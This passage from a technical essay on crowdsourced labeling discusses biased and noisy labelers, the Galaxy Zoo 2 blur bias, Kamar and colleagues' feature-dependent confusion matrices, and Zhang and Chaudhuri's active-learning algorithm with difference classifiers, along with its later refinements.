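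Results on real crowds are less encouraging. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that methods based on confusion matrices were less accurate on average across datasets than a majority vote. Employers usually buy five or more labels per item and select workers by their record, which leaves few workers with reversed labels to correct. A full confusion matrix also takes many labels to estimate. With eight classes, it has 56 independent entries per worker, too many to estimate reliably from 40 labeled items.

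### Advice from someone with a known leaning

Even the spammer on Mechanical Turk occasionally rated a site porn. Ipeirotis estimated the chance of this at 0.85% for a porn site and 0.05% for a general one. If 15% of sites are porn, such a rating raises the probability that a site is porn from 15% to 74%. The estimate is based on only a handful of ratings, but it illustrates how a strongly biased labeler can be informative when a label goes against the bias.

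Political scientists have studied the same effect in advice. Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, modeled a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advisers, and showed that under some reasonable conditions the decision maker benefits from consulting a biased one, even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

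Suppose a minister thinks a project has an 80% chance of being good. She can ask one of three advisers. Each adviser has one error rate for good projects and another for bad ones, and the two rates average 25%.

| Adviser | Opposes good projects | Supports bad projects | Chance the project is bad if the adviser opposes it | Minister's error rate after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward projects | 0% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
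| Neutral | 25% | 25% | 43% | 20% |
| Leans against projects | 50% | 0% | 33% | 20% |

Without advice the minister would go ahead and be wrong 20% of the time. If the neutral adviser opposed the project, it would still be more likely good than bad, so she would go ahead anyway. Only the adviser who shares her leaning can change her mind. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, likewise attribute to Calvert the result that a policy maker learns most from an adviser with a similar predisposition. But Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, argues that such advice will usually reinforce what the person already believes, and that if information is costly the bias can become permanent.

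People don't always choose the most informative adviser. In *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024), 201 participants guessed the color of a ball after consulting one of two experts. In one condition, eight of the ten balls were blue. The "blue" expert knew the color 30% of the time and otherwise said blue. The "red" expert knew it 70% of the time and otherwise said red. Consulting the blue expert cuts the error rate from 20% to 14%, whereas the red expert's advice is never strong enough to justify guessing red. Participants nevertheless chose the red expert in about three quarters of decisions. Like the employer who keeps worker B, they seem to have judged the experts by overall reliability rather than by how each answer should affect their guess.

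Reversal and discounting both assume that the labeler's habits stay fixed. Advisers with their own interests may adjust what they say. In the mediation model in *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003), even a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not it will. Only a mediator who is effectively on a party's side can credibly advise that party to make a concession. Spammers on Mechanical Turk adjust too, for example by choosing the most common class to keep their error rate low.

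### Errors that vary within a class

A confusion matrix has one row for each class, so it assumes the same pattern of error for every item in the class. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in a simulation of dermatologists who label skin images. All images with the same consensus diagnosis share one set of probabilities for the wrong labels, regardless of what each image shows.

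Suppose a worker labels English-language sites correctly and reverses the labels of all other sites, and each group of sites makes up half of each class. Every cell of the worker's confusion matrix is then 50%, and the worker's expected cost is 0.5, the same as worker B's. With a separate matrix for each language group, the expected cost would be zero. An employer who didn't consider language would therefore discard a worker whose labels are perfectly informative.

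The soft labels can also be wrong even when the matrix is correct on average. For the resident who overlooks every faint nodule, the matrix gives every abnormal scan a 30% chance of a miss, whether or not the nodule is faint. If all the labelers share this blind spot, their errors are no longer independent given the true class, and Dawid and Skene's method will treat their agreement as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

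## Galaxy Zoo 2: a crowd that shares one error

The volunteers of Galaxy Zoo 2 shared a blind spot of this kind. In 2009 and 2010, visitors to the project's website looked at pictures of galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and answered questions about each galaxy's shape. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies by 83,943 volunteers. Volunteers first said whether the galaxy was smooth and rounded or had a disk or other features, such as spiral arms. They could also answer that the picture showed a star or an image fault.

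Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, studied the answers to this question for 91,000 of the galaxies. They had 2.5 million labels from 46,000 volunteers, an average of 27 labels per galaxy. For each galaxy, they also had 52 features that software had measured and a reference label from the project's catalog. According to the reference labels, 73% of the galaxies were disks and 27% were smooth.

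The majority of 20 volunteers contradicted the reference label on 23% of the galaxies. Labeling every galaxy a disk would have been wrong on 27%.

### Why the volunteers err together

A distant galaxy looks small and faint, and the atmosphere and the telescope blur it further. The blur can hide its spiral arms, so that a disk looks smooth to everyone. *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies* (Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider, 2018) shows a galaxy that more than 95% of volunteers in the original Galaxy Zoo called elliptical, that project's name for the smooth type. A sharper Hubble Space Telescope image shows its spiral arms.

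Volunteers' main error is to call disks smooth, because a smooth galaxy still looks smooth when blurred. *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning* (2023) models volunteers as never calling a smooth galaxy a disk. In its model, the chance that they call a disk smooth approaches 100% as the resolution falls and zero as it rises.

For one strip of sky, Willett and colleagues also had better images, each combining about 50 exposures. Volunteers who saw these images chose "features or disk" more often, for near and distant galaxies alike.

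A majority vote cannot correct an error that most volunteers share, and a larger majority does not show that the error is absent. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues compared galaxies of similar physical size, brightness and distance, and measured how far the share of spirals still depended on the sharpness of the image. In the uncorrected votes from the original Galaxy Zoo, this bias did not clearly decrease when they kept only galaxies on which more volunteers agreed. Weighting the volunteers doesn't help much either. Galaxy Zoo 2 gave less weight to people who often disagreed with the others, which limits the influence of careless volunteers but could also penalize someone who sees faint spiral arms that the rest miss.

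### A confusion matrix for each galaxy

Kamar and colleagues let the confusion matrix depend on the galaxy's features. Their fullest model describes how a label arises in four steps:

1. The galaxy has a true class, drawn according to the overall share of each class.
2. The galaxy's features determine a confusion matrix that all volunteers share. For a disk, for example, the matrix might give a high chance of the label "smooth" if the galaxy is small and a low chance if it is large.
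3. Each volunteer also has a personal confusion matrix, which is the same for every galaxy.
4. The volunteer's label follows a weighted mixture of the shared and personal matrices.

For a galaxy with features x and true class c, the row of the shared matrix is

softmax(xΩ_c + ε_c)

where Ω_c contains a weight for each feature and each possible label, and ε_c contains a starting value for each label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If m is the weight on the shared matrix for a given volunteer, the chance of each label is m times the entry in the shared matrix plus (1 − m) times the entry in the personal one.

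The model estimates the weights, the matrices and the unknown classes together, using the volunteers' labels and any available reference labels. It starts by assuming that volunteers are right more often than wrong. It also starts with a larger m for people who have labeled few galaxies, because a handful of labels is too few to estimate a personal matrix. In the researchers' samples of 1,000 galaxies, the average volunteer had labeled only three or four.

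Some invented numbers show the effect of the features. Suppose that 73% of galaxies are disks and 27% are smooth, and that a third of each class look small. A volunteer says "smooth" for 95% of smooth galaxies, 80% of small disks and 5% of large disks, which works out to 30% of all disks.

If 17 of 20 volunteers call a small galaxy smooth, a model with one matrix for all galaxies uses the 30% figure and gives about a one in 44,000 chance that it is a disk. With a separate matrix for small galaxies, the model uses the 80% figure and the chance is 90%. The three votes for "disk" are closer to the average of four for a small disk than to the average of one for a smooth galaxy.

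The table gives each method's expected accuracy on these invented galaxies, assuming that the confusion matrices are known and that the volunteers err independently given the galaxy's class and size.

| Method | 3 volunteers per galaxy | 20 volunteers per galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78% | 76% |
| One confusion matrix for all galaxies | 84% | 80% |
| Separate matrices for small and large galaxies | 91% | 96% |

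More volunteers make the single-matrix model worse. With three volunteers, the model labels a galaxy a disk if it gets at least one "disk" vote, and about half of small disks do. With 20 volunteers, it takes six votes, and a small disk gets only four on average.

### Results with reference labels

Kamar and colleagues split each sample of galaxies in half. They gave the models some or all of the reference labels for one half and tested them on the other. In one run with 1,000 galaxies and all the reference labels for the training half, the majority vote was right on 76% of galaxies and the fullest model on 94%. The model corrected 75% of the majority's errors, or about 90 of 120 in the 500-galaxy test half, and got only one galaxy wrong that the majority had right.

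The 500 reference labels led to those 90 corrections on galaxies that had no reference label. They also replace about 120 wrong majority labels in the training half. If the same correction worked equally well on the other 90,000 galaxies, it would fix about 16,000 more labels.

But the model as built might not achieve that. Accuracy depended on the percentage of training galaxies with reference labels, and this relationship was much the same in samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 galaxies. Yet a given percentage means a hundred times as many labels in the largest sample as in the smallest. Kamar and colleagues explain that the model has to account for both the reference labels and the volunteers' labels, and the ratio between them determines how much each counts. A few hundred reference labels could therefore have little influence in a large catalog. The researchers suggest giving the reference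 labels extra weight.

With some reference labels, the models with features outperformed the others. Without any, the votes on small galaxies could mean either that most small galaxies are smooth or that small disks look smooth. The assumption that volunteers are usually right favors the first explanation, which is wrong.

In samples of 1,000 galaxies with all training labels available, using more than three volunteers per galaxy improved the models with features but lowered the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method and three other models without features. Using features also helped more than raising the number of volunteers from three to 20 did under majority voting. As with repeated readings of a nodule, the extra labels mostly repeated an existing error.

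### Choosing which galaxies to check

Kamar and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing the next galaxy for an expert to label:

- *Random selection* picks any galaxy that the expert has not yet labeled.
- *Entropy* is a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the galaxy with the highest entropy, H = −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the model's probability for class j.
- *Information gain* picks the galaxy whose label is expected to reduce the total entropy of all the galaxies the most.

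For galaxy i, with true class t_i, the information gain is

IG_i = Σ_j P(t_i = j) Σ_k [H(t_k) − H(t_k | t_i = j)]

The inner sum is the drop in entropy over all galaxies k if the expert says galaxy i belongs to class j. The outer sum weights each possible answer by the model's probability for it. Unlike entropy, this rule accounts for carry-over, so one might expect it to do better when many galaxies share an error.

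The researchers compared the rules on samples of 100 galaxies with 20 volunteer labels each. Both entropy and information gain improved accuracy faster than random selection, but information gain did no better than entropy. According to the researchers, this is because an expert's label may contradict the volunteers' labels, which can raise the entropy after a query. They calculate only one query ahead, so they can miss the value of such a label.

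Suppose the model gives each of 30 small galaxies a 99% probability of being smooth, and the expert says that one of them is a disk. The model's confidence in the other 29 should now fall, which raises total entropy even though the answer has revealed the model's most important error. The information-gain rule lowers the query's score because of that rise. It also gives the disk answer a weight of only 1%, because it relies on the model's own probabilities, which the shared error has distorted. The entropy rule has a related weakness, since it seldom selects galaxies that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

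Information gain is also slow, because it reruns the model for every possible answer on every candidate galaxy. With 50 candidates and three classes, one query takes 150 runs. At the running times that Kamar and colleagues report for the model with features and a single shared matrix, those runs take about six and a half minutes. With 500 candidates in a sample of 1,000 galaxies, one query would take nearly eight hours.

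Later Galaxy Zoo projects used a similar idea to decide where to spend volunteers' time. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), choosing the galaxies most informative for training a neural network cut the number of labeled galaxies needed by up to 35 to 60%, depending on the feature. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) describes the live version, which collected 40 classifications for the most informative galaxies and at least five for the rest. Because these queries went to volunteers, they could not reveal an error that all the volunteers shared.

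### Where the reference labels come from

Kamar and colleagues call the reference labels "ground truth" and treat them as expert labels in their experiments. They say that experts compared volunteers' labels with expert ones and used the analysis to design a correction. But the correction that Willett and colleagues describe is a statistical adjustment of the volunteers' own votes, and no astronomer relabeled the galaxies to produce it. It works as follows:

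1. Group the galaxies by true brightness, physical size and distance.
2. For each combination of brightness and size, take the ratio of disk votes to smooth votes among the nearest galaxies as a baseline.
3. Assume that galaxies of the same brightness and size have the same mix of shapes at every distance the survey covers.
4. For each more distant group, find the factor that brings its ratio up to the baseline, and multiply the ratio of every galaxy in the group by that factor.

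Suppose nearby galaxies of a certain brightness and size receive 60% disk votes and distant ones 30%. The ratios of disk to smooth votes are 1.5 and 0.43, so the correction factor is 3.5. The correction raises a distant galaxy with 25% disk votes to 54%, which changes its label from smooth to disk. The same happens to every distant galaxy in the group with between 22% and 50% disk votes. A galaxy with 5% rises only to 16%, and one with no disk votes stays at zero.

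The 23% figure therefore measures how often the majority differed from the adjusted votes, not how often astronomers would have overruled the volunteers. The 94% likewise measures agreement with the adjusted votes. The model had the raw votes and the galaxy's size, both inputs to the adjustment, so it could score well by learning the adjustment formula. The models with features had a built-in advantage because a model with one confusion matrix for all galaxies could not reproduce an adjustment that varies with size and distance.

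Kamar and colleagues also don't explain how they turned the adjusted vote fractions into single classes. The catalog flags a galaxy as clearly smooth or clearly a disk only if the adjusted fraction is at least 80%. If they used those flags, they left out the galaxies with the least certain reference labels.

Kamar and colleagues write that majority voting underestimates the share of smooth galaxies over a range of sizes. This adds to the doubt, because majority voting should overestimate that share if volunteers mistake disks for smooth galaxies. Their wording may be a slip, and the accuracy figures don't depend on it.

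The adjustment leaves some errors in place. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues found that the version for the original Galaxy Zoo did little to correct galaxies on which nearly all volunteers agreed. If the same is true of Galaxy Zoo 2, a disk that almost everyone called smooth would have the wrong reference label, and a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. Hart, Bamford and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo*, added that correcting the average vote for a group does not necessarily correct the individual galaxies. They released new adjusted votes whose whole distribution at each distance matches that of nearby galaxies. This method still cannot correct a galaxy with no votes for a feature.

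Willett and colleagues compared their results with labels from professional astronomers. Among galaxies with an adjusted fraction of at least 80%, one expert's catalog agreed on 97% of the smooth galaxies and 95% of the disks. This is reassuring for clear cases. But the catalog covered only 4.5% of the Galaxy Zoo 2 sample, all brighter galaxies, so it provides little evidence about the small, faint ones, for which the correction matters most.

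None of this casts doubt on the shared error, which the Hubble picture and the combined exposures show without any adjustment. The experiments also show that a model can learn a correction that depends on an item's features without being told the correction's form. But they don't establish what a real astronomer's label would be worth. An astronomer looking at the same blurred picture may also miss the spiral arms. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues found that labels from a large expert catalog were less biased than the volunteers' but still depended on image quality.

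A program that other researchers had trained on expert labels showed even less bias. It used color, shape and concentration of light, which indicate a galaxy's type even when the arms are invisible. (The comparison with its own training labels was too noisy to be conclusive, and a program that relies on color will misjudge unusual galaxies such as red spirals.)

A useful expert query for this crowd may therefore need a sharper picture more than a better-trained observer. Where sharp pictures exist, astronomers can also blur them and show them to volunteers, as a later Galaxy Zoo project did with Hubble images. Astronomers know each galaxy's type from the original picture, so they can measure how often blur leads volunteers to label a disk galaxy as smooth.

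## Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm: predicting where heuristic and expert differ

Kamar and colleagues' model learned how the volunteers' errors varied with a galaxy's features and used that pattern to correct the volunteers' labels. Zhang and Chaudhuri use the same kind of pattern to decide whom to ask. Their algorithm predicts whether the heuristic and the expert would label each item differently, and queries the expert only where it predicts a difference.

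### A threshold that more labels cannot correct

Suppose a program gives each lung scan a score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician calls a scan abnormal if its score is at least 0.5. The hospital wants to learn this threshold from a resident's labels.

A noisy resident gives the wrong label on a random 20% of scans. Measured against this resident's labels, a threshold of 0.5 is therefore wrong 20% of the time. Moving the threshold to some other value c changes the predicted label of every scan between c and 0.5. On those scans the prediction now contradicts the resident 80% of the time instead of 20%, so the measured error is

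0.2 + 0.6 × |c − 0.5|

This is lowest at c = 0.5. The noise raises the measured error of good thresholds but doesn't change which threshold is best, and with enough labels the program will find it.

A biased resident agrees with the physician except on scans that score between 0.5 and 0.6, which this resident always calls normal. The measured error is now |c − 0.6|, so the program settles on 0.6. The biased resident makes only half as many mistakes as the noisy one, but the program will mislabel 10% of scans however many of this resident's labels the hospital buys.

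### Missed disagreements become training labels

An obvious remedy is to train a difference classifier. The physician and the resident both label a sample of scans, and the program learns to recognize the scans they label differently. The physician then labels the scans that the classifier flags, and the resident labels the rest.

A difference classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it flags a scan on which the resident and the expert would have agreed, the hospital pays for an unnecessary expert query but still gets the right label. If it misses a disagreement, the resident's wrong label goes into the training data unchecked. Ordinary training counts both mistakes equally, and Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that this can make the method inconsistent.

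Suppose the difference classifier can flag only whole quarters of the score range, perhaps because it works from a coarse description of each scan. The biased resident's mistakes all lie in the quarter from 0.5 to 0.75. Flagging that quarter would cause false alarms on 15% of all scans, while flagging nothing would miss disagreements on 10%. A classifier trained to minimize its mistakes therefore flags nothing, so the resident labels every scan and the threshold ends up at 0.6 again. Training the difference classifier on more expert labels doesn't help, because flagging nothing is already its most accurate option.

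If missed disagreements have to stay below, say, 1% of scans, the difference classifier must flag every scan from 0.5 to 0.75. The physician then labels a quarter of all scans, and the resident would have been right on 60% of those. But every training label is correct, and the program finds the threshold at 0.5.

A more flexible difference classifier could have flagged exactly the range from 0.5 to 0.6, but the problem remains whenever the available classifiers cannot match the true pattern of differences. If a share η of the training labels is wrong, the measured error of any threshold is off by at most η, so the threshold that looks best can have a true error up to 2η higher than that of the best one. The lower the target error, the fewer disagreements the program can miss, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that it will stay within that limit.

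### The algorithm step by step

Zhang and Chaudhuri add a difference classifier to an existing form of active learning that queries only items in the disagreement region. Langford and his co-authors had introduced A² (for "agnostic active"), the first active-learning algorithm that works with arbitrary forms of noise.

The new algorithm begins with a random sample that the expert labels. It then works in rounds. Write ε for the *excess error* that the program allows in a given round, meaning how much worse its classifier may be than the best one available. This allowance is 1/2 in the first round and halves in each later round, so a final target of 1% takes seven rounds. Each round has five steps:

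1. Find the disagreement region. To test an item, the program trains the best classifier it can on the current labels, and then the best classifier that gives this item the opposite label. If the second has an error more than 1.5ε above the first, every good candidate agrees on the item, and it lies outside the region.
2. Draw random items from inside the region and buy both the expert's and the heuristic's label for each.
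3. Train a difference classifier on these pairs of labels. Among all difference classifiers that miss few enough disagreements, choose the one that flags the fewest items.
4. Draw a fresh random sample of all items. Infer the labels of those outside the region. Inside it, query the expert on flagged items and the heuristic on the rest. The program doubles the sample until it is large enough for the round's target, because the necessary size depends on an error rate that nobody knows in advance.
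5. Discard the candidate classifiers that fit the new labels poorly, halve ε and start the next round with a new difference classifier.

For step 3, write g for a difference classifier, hᵢ and eᵢ for the heuristic's and the expert's label on item i, m for the number of items with both labels, and p for the estimated share of all items that lie in the region. The program solves

minimize the number of items with g(xᵢ) = "differ"

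subject to (number of items with g(xᵢ) = "agree" and hᵢ ≠ eᵢ) ≤ mε / 256p

With high probability, this cap keeps missed disagreements below ε/64 of all items. The heuristic therefore adds a smaller share of wrong labels each round.

The inferred labels in step 4 can also differ from the expert's, because the expert may not follow any of the candidate classifiers exactly. These errors cannot change how the remaining candidates rank, because the candidates all agree outside the disagreement region and a wrong label there affects them equally.

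### Training only inside the disagreement region

Training a difference classifier also takes expert labels, and it could take as many as the method saves. Zhang and Chaudhuri reduce the number needed by training the classifier only on items in the disagreement region, since the program doesn't query anyone about the others.

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 scans and can tolerate missed disagreements on 1% of them, or 1,000 scans. A difference classifier for all scans needs a miss rate of at most 1%. But if the disagreement region contains only 5,000 scans, the classifier can miss 1,000 of them, or 20%, and it needs far fewer labels to meet that lower standard.

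The number of labels also depends on how flexible the difference classifier is. Flexibility is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of items that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds with a fixed direction and 2 for intervals on a line. If the difference classifiers have VC dimension d′, learning one with a miss rate of r takes about d′/r labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Training on all items therefore takes about d′/ε labels, and training inside the region takes about d′p/ε. With d′ = 10, ε = 1% and p = 5%, training inside the region takes about 50 labels instead of 1,000.

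The advantage grows with each round as long as the region keeps shrinking. If the physician follows a threshold exactly, the region's width is roughly proportional to ε, so p/ε stays about the same and each round needs about the same number of labels to train the difference classifier. With training on all scans, the number of labels needed would double each round.

### What the theorems guarantee

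The guarantees depend on what Zhang and Chaudhuri call Assumption 1. Take the best classifier for the task and all others that label at most a share r of items differently from it, and consider the disagreement region of this group. The assumption is that for every r and every η > 0, some available difference classifier

- misses disagreements in this region on at most a share η of all items, and
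- flags at most a share α(r, η) of all items in this region.

A difference classifier that flags everything meets the first condition. The second condition defines α, which measures how useful the heuristic is. If α is almost as large as the region, the expert has to label nearly everything in it.

The first theorem guarantees consistency if Assumption 1 holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, the final classifier's error against the expert's labels is at most ε above that of the best classifier in its class. The guarantee doesn't require α to be small.

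The second theorem limits the number of expert queries. Write d for the VC dimension of the classifiers for the main task and ν for the error of the best of them. In a round with target ε, the program needs a sample of about d(ν + ε)/ε² items. Ordinary active learning asks the expert about every sampled item in the disagreement region, which is a share p. The new algorithm asks only about the flagged ones, a share of roughly α + ε, plus about d′p/ε items to train the difference classifier. Over all rounds, the number of expert queries is at most on the order of

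A × d(ν²/ε² + 1) + θ × d′(ν/ε + 1)

while the corresponding limit for ordinary active learning is

θ × d(ν²/ε² + 1)

The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the largest ratio between the size of the disagreement region and the radius r of the group of classifiers that defines it. A is a similar ratio that counts only the flagged part of the region:

A = the largest value, over all r ≥ ε, of (α(2ν + r, r/1024) + r) / (2ν + r)

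The heuristic therefore saves expert labels if A is much smaller than θ. When ν is above zero and ε is small, the first term grows as 1/ε², while the number of labels needed to train the difference classifier grows only as 1/ε, so training that classifier takes a smaller share of the labels as ε shrinks.

If some classifier matches the expert perfectly, ν is zero, and both terms may be equally large. In that case, Zhang and Chaudhuri advise using a simpler class of difference classifiers. There are also fewer expert queries to save. About ten can locate an exact threshold among 1,000 scans, so the threshold example illustrates the danger of missed disagreements better than it illustrates the savings.

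A difference classifier can always meet the first condition of Assumption 1 by flagging everything, as one reviewer's comments on Zhang and Chaudhuri's conference paper imply. Another reviewer considered the assumption very strong, especially that condition. A third asked the harder question of which pairs of labelers have a good difference classifier and how one could tell. The paper offers no test to run beforehand. A hospital could see during training that the classifier was flagging nearly everything, but it would already have paid for the expert labels used to train it.

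### A linear example

Zhang and Chaudhuri apply the second theorem to *linear classifiers*, which divide items with a flat boundary. The items are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, and each boundary passes through the center. In two dimensions, the ball is a disk and the boundary is a line. Two such classifiers give different labels in a pair of opposite wedges, and the difference classifiers in the example flag regions of this shape. The difference classifiers have a VC dimension of at most 5d, and θ is at most about √d.

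If one of these difference classifiers misses no disagreements and flags a share g of all items, then A is at most the larger of g/ν and 1. The table applies the formulas with 100 dimensions, a best classifier that is wrong on 10% of items, d′ = 500, and θ = 10.

| Share of items flagged | Expert queries, ε = 1% | Expert queries, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No heuristic used | 101,000 | 10.0 million |
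| 10% | 65,000 | 1.5 million |
| 50% | 106,000 | 5.5 million |
| 100% | 156,000 | 10.5 million |

When the difference classifier flags 10% of items, the heuristic cuts expert queries by about a third at the looser target and by 85% at the stricter one. When the classifier flags half of the items, the looser target takes slightly more expert queries than using no heuristic, because training the classifier takes more queries than the classifier saves.

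These figures compare two upper bounds with their constants and logarithms dropped, so they show how the savings depend on g and ε but do not predict a real budget. They also leave out the cost of the heuristic's labels, as the third reviewer noticed. At the stricter target with 10% flagged, the heuristic would label about 9.5 million items. If twenty heuristic labels cost as much as one expert label, this adds the equivalent of 475,000 expert labels and raises the total from 1.5 million to about 2 million.

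The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. In the earlier example, training a difference classifier inside the region took on the order of 50 expert labels. With the constants included and a 5% chance of failure allowed, the algorithm's formula gives about 50 million. Even for a simple threshold, the initial sample would take more than a billion expert labels. The constants are needed for the proof and don't reflect how many labels the method needs in practice, but the paper has no experiments that would show that number. Someone applying the method would have to choose the cap and the sample sizes by trial and error, and would lose the formal guarantee.

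### Mistakes near the boundary

How many expert queries the algorithm saves depends on where the heuristic goes wrong. If a resident mislabels scans with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the mistakes soon stop mattering, because once the disagreement region has narrowed to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the program infers the labels of those scans without asking anybody.

The biased resident who mislabels scans between 0.5 and 0.6 is less useful. While the region extends from 0.2 to 0.8, the resident is wrong on a sixth of it, and the resident's labels can still save many expert queries. Once the region narrows to 0.45 to 0.55, the resident calls every scan in it normal and is wrong on half of it. Predicting where the resident and the physician differ then means predicting which scans the physician calls abnormal, which is the original problem. The third reviewer suspected that, without strong assumptions,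 learning the difference classifier could take nearly as many labels as learning the target.

Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that if the heuristic differs from the expert only near the boundary, the algorithm saves expert labels in the early rounds. Later, the difference classifier flags everything, and the number of queries is of the same order as without a heuristic. They recommend switching to ordinary active learning at that point.

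In *Learning from Weak Teachers*, Urner, Ben David and Shamir (2012) had based their model on "weak teachers", labelers that are likely to be right in regions where all items have the same true label but may become less reliable near the boundary between classes. The learner starts with a random sample that a weak teacher has labeled and can ask an expert for the correct labels of items it chooses. Urner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the weak labels reduce the number of expert labels the learner needs.

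This assumption fits a resident who struggles with borderline scans, but not one who consistently misreads one kind of scan. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's example, the data fall into clusters and the heuristic mislabels every item in one of them. Its labels in that cluster all agree, so under Urner and colleagues' assumption they would look like the most trustworthy kind. A difference classifier can learn to flag the cluster if the expert labels some of its items and the available features distinguish it from the other clusters.

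One reviewer of Zhang and Chaudhuri's paper preferred to think of the heuristic as an existing classifier, such as one from an older system or trained on different data. Such a classifier is useful if its errors are easy to "amend". For example, if an old program fails only on scans from a new type of scanner, its errors are easy to amend, even if it fails on every one of those scans.

### Random errors

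The noisy resident shows why Zhang and Chaudhuri consider their algorithm suboptimal for random errors. This resident's mistakes have no pattern, so the difference classifier misses disagreements on 20% of any group of scans it leaves unflagged. At a target of 1%, the algorithm allows missed disagreements on only about 0.016% of all scans. The resident can therefore label fewer than one scan in a thousand, and the physician has to label nearly all the scans in the disagreement region.

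Yet the noisy resident's labels would have led to the right threshold without any expert queries. The cap treats every missed disagreement as a possible source of bias, even though random errors on opposite sides of the threshold cancel out.

A heuristic as good as the expert can cause the same problem if the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the physician gives an unusual answer 10% of the time on any scan, and the heuristic is a second physician with the same habits. Their labels differ on 18% of scans. The second physician's labels would train the program just as well as the first's, but the difference classifier would have to flag nearly every scan.

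### A heuristic that is always wrong

Zhang and Chaudhuri write that if the heuristic's labels are the complete opposite of the expert's, no algorithm can be consistent and also save expert labels. With two classes, this is not true in general, because the program can reverse the heuristic's labels once it has established that they are the opposite of the expert's.

In the threshold example, a reversed resident calls scans abnormal below 0.5 and normal above it. If the physician is known to follow an exact threshold, the program can find the point where the resident's labels change and ask the physician about the nearest scan on each side. If the physician calls the lower one normal and the higher one abnormal, the threshold must lie between them, and the program has located it with two expert queries instead of about ten.

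The same idea works when no classifier matches the expert exactly. Suppose the physician checks 598 random scans and the resident's label is the opposite every time. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the resident reverses at least 99.5% of labels. After the hospital reverses them, at most 0.5% are wrong, so the program's excess error from this source is at most 1%. If the two labels agree on even one scan, the hospital can return to ordinary active learning, which keeps the method consistent for every other heuristic. The number of checks grows with 1/ε, while the number of queries in ordinary active learning grows with ν²/ε². For any ν above zero, the checks therefore require fewer physician labels once ε is small enough.

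The claim does hold for methods that can only use the heuristic's labels unchanged, including Zhang and Chaudhuri's. Their difference classifier would flag every scan and send it to the expert, although with two classes, knowing that the expert disagrees with the heuristic is enough to determine the expert's label.

Reversing the labels flagged by Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm would be unsafe because the algorithm places no firm limit on false alarms. In the example with quarters, the difference classifier flags everything from 0.5 to 0.75, but the resident is right from 0.6 upward. Reversing the flagged labels would correct 10% of scans and make 15% wrong. Reversing labels safely without asking the expert would require limits on both false alarms and missed differences. With three or more classes, knowing that the heuristic is wrong is not enough to correct the label, since at least two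 other labels remain possible.

### Later methods for bias and noise

In *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (2022), Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues wanted a method that tolerates random corruption and needs no difference classifier. Their algorithm, WL-AC, queries the expert on randomly chosen items in the disagreement region and uses the answers to correct the measured error of each candidate classifier.

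Write c for a candidate classifier and P for the probability that the program queries the expert about an item. The item adds this amount to the candidate's measured error:

[c(x) ≠ h] + w × ([c(x) ≠ e] − [c(x) ≠ h])

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1/P if the expert labels the item and 0 if not, so it averages 1. The two terms with the heuristic's label h therefore cancel on average, leaving the candidate's error against the expert's label e. This holds whatever mistakes the heuristic makes.

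Suppose there are 1,000 scans, evenly spread, and the physician labels a random 10% of them. According to the biased resident's labels, a threshold of 0.6 makes no errors and a threshold of 0.5 makes 100. The physician checks about ten scans between 0.5 and 0.6 and disagrees with the resident on all of them. Each of these disagreements counts for ten scans, so the correction adds 100 errors to the threshold of 0.6 and removes 100 from the threshold of 0.5. According to the noisy resident's labels, the threshold of 0.5 appears to make 200 errors. The physician finds about 20 of the resident's mistakes, and the correction removes all 200 errors.

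Checks that confirm the heuristic's label add nothing to the correction, so if the heuristic is usually right, the estimate is more stable and the program can query the expert less often. At the start of each round, WL-AC measures the heuristic's error rate inside the current disagreement region and sets the query probability accordingly. If the heuristic is too inaccurate, WL-AC stops using its labels. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of expert queries in a round is at most of the same order as the number needed without a heuristic.

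Chen and colleagues guarantee savings when the heuristic's errors are spread evenly over the disagreement region. Their analysis uses a number κ, the largest ratio between the heuristic's error rates on any two items in the region. If κ is close to 1 and the heuristic is wrong on 10% of items, the expert queries fall to about a tenth, plus the queries needed to measure the error rate. But the biased resident is always wrong on some scans and never on others, which makes κ infinite. The estimate would still be correct for this resident, but the theorem would not guarantee any savings. Zhang and Chaudhuri's method has an advantage here if a simple difference classifier can find the resident's mistakes. Chen and colleagues list combining the two approaches as an open question.

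Zhang and Chaudhuri tested a simplified version of WL-AC on handwritten digits with added visual noise. They set κ to 1 without measuring it and used a small neural network, for which the full algorithm would be impractical. With a heuristic that made random errors, the simplified version saved up to 80% of expert queries. When the error level reached 50%, it lost the benefit of uncertainty sampling.

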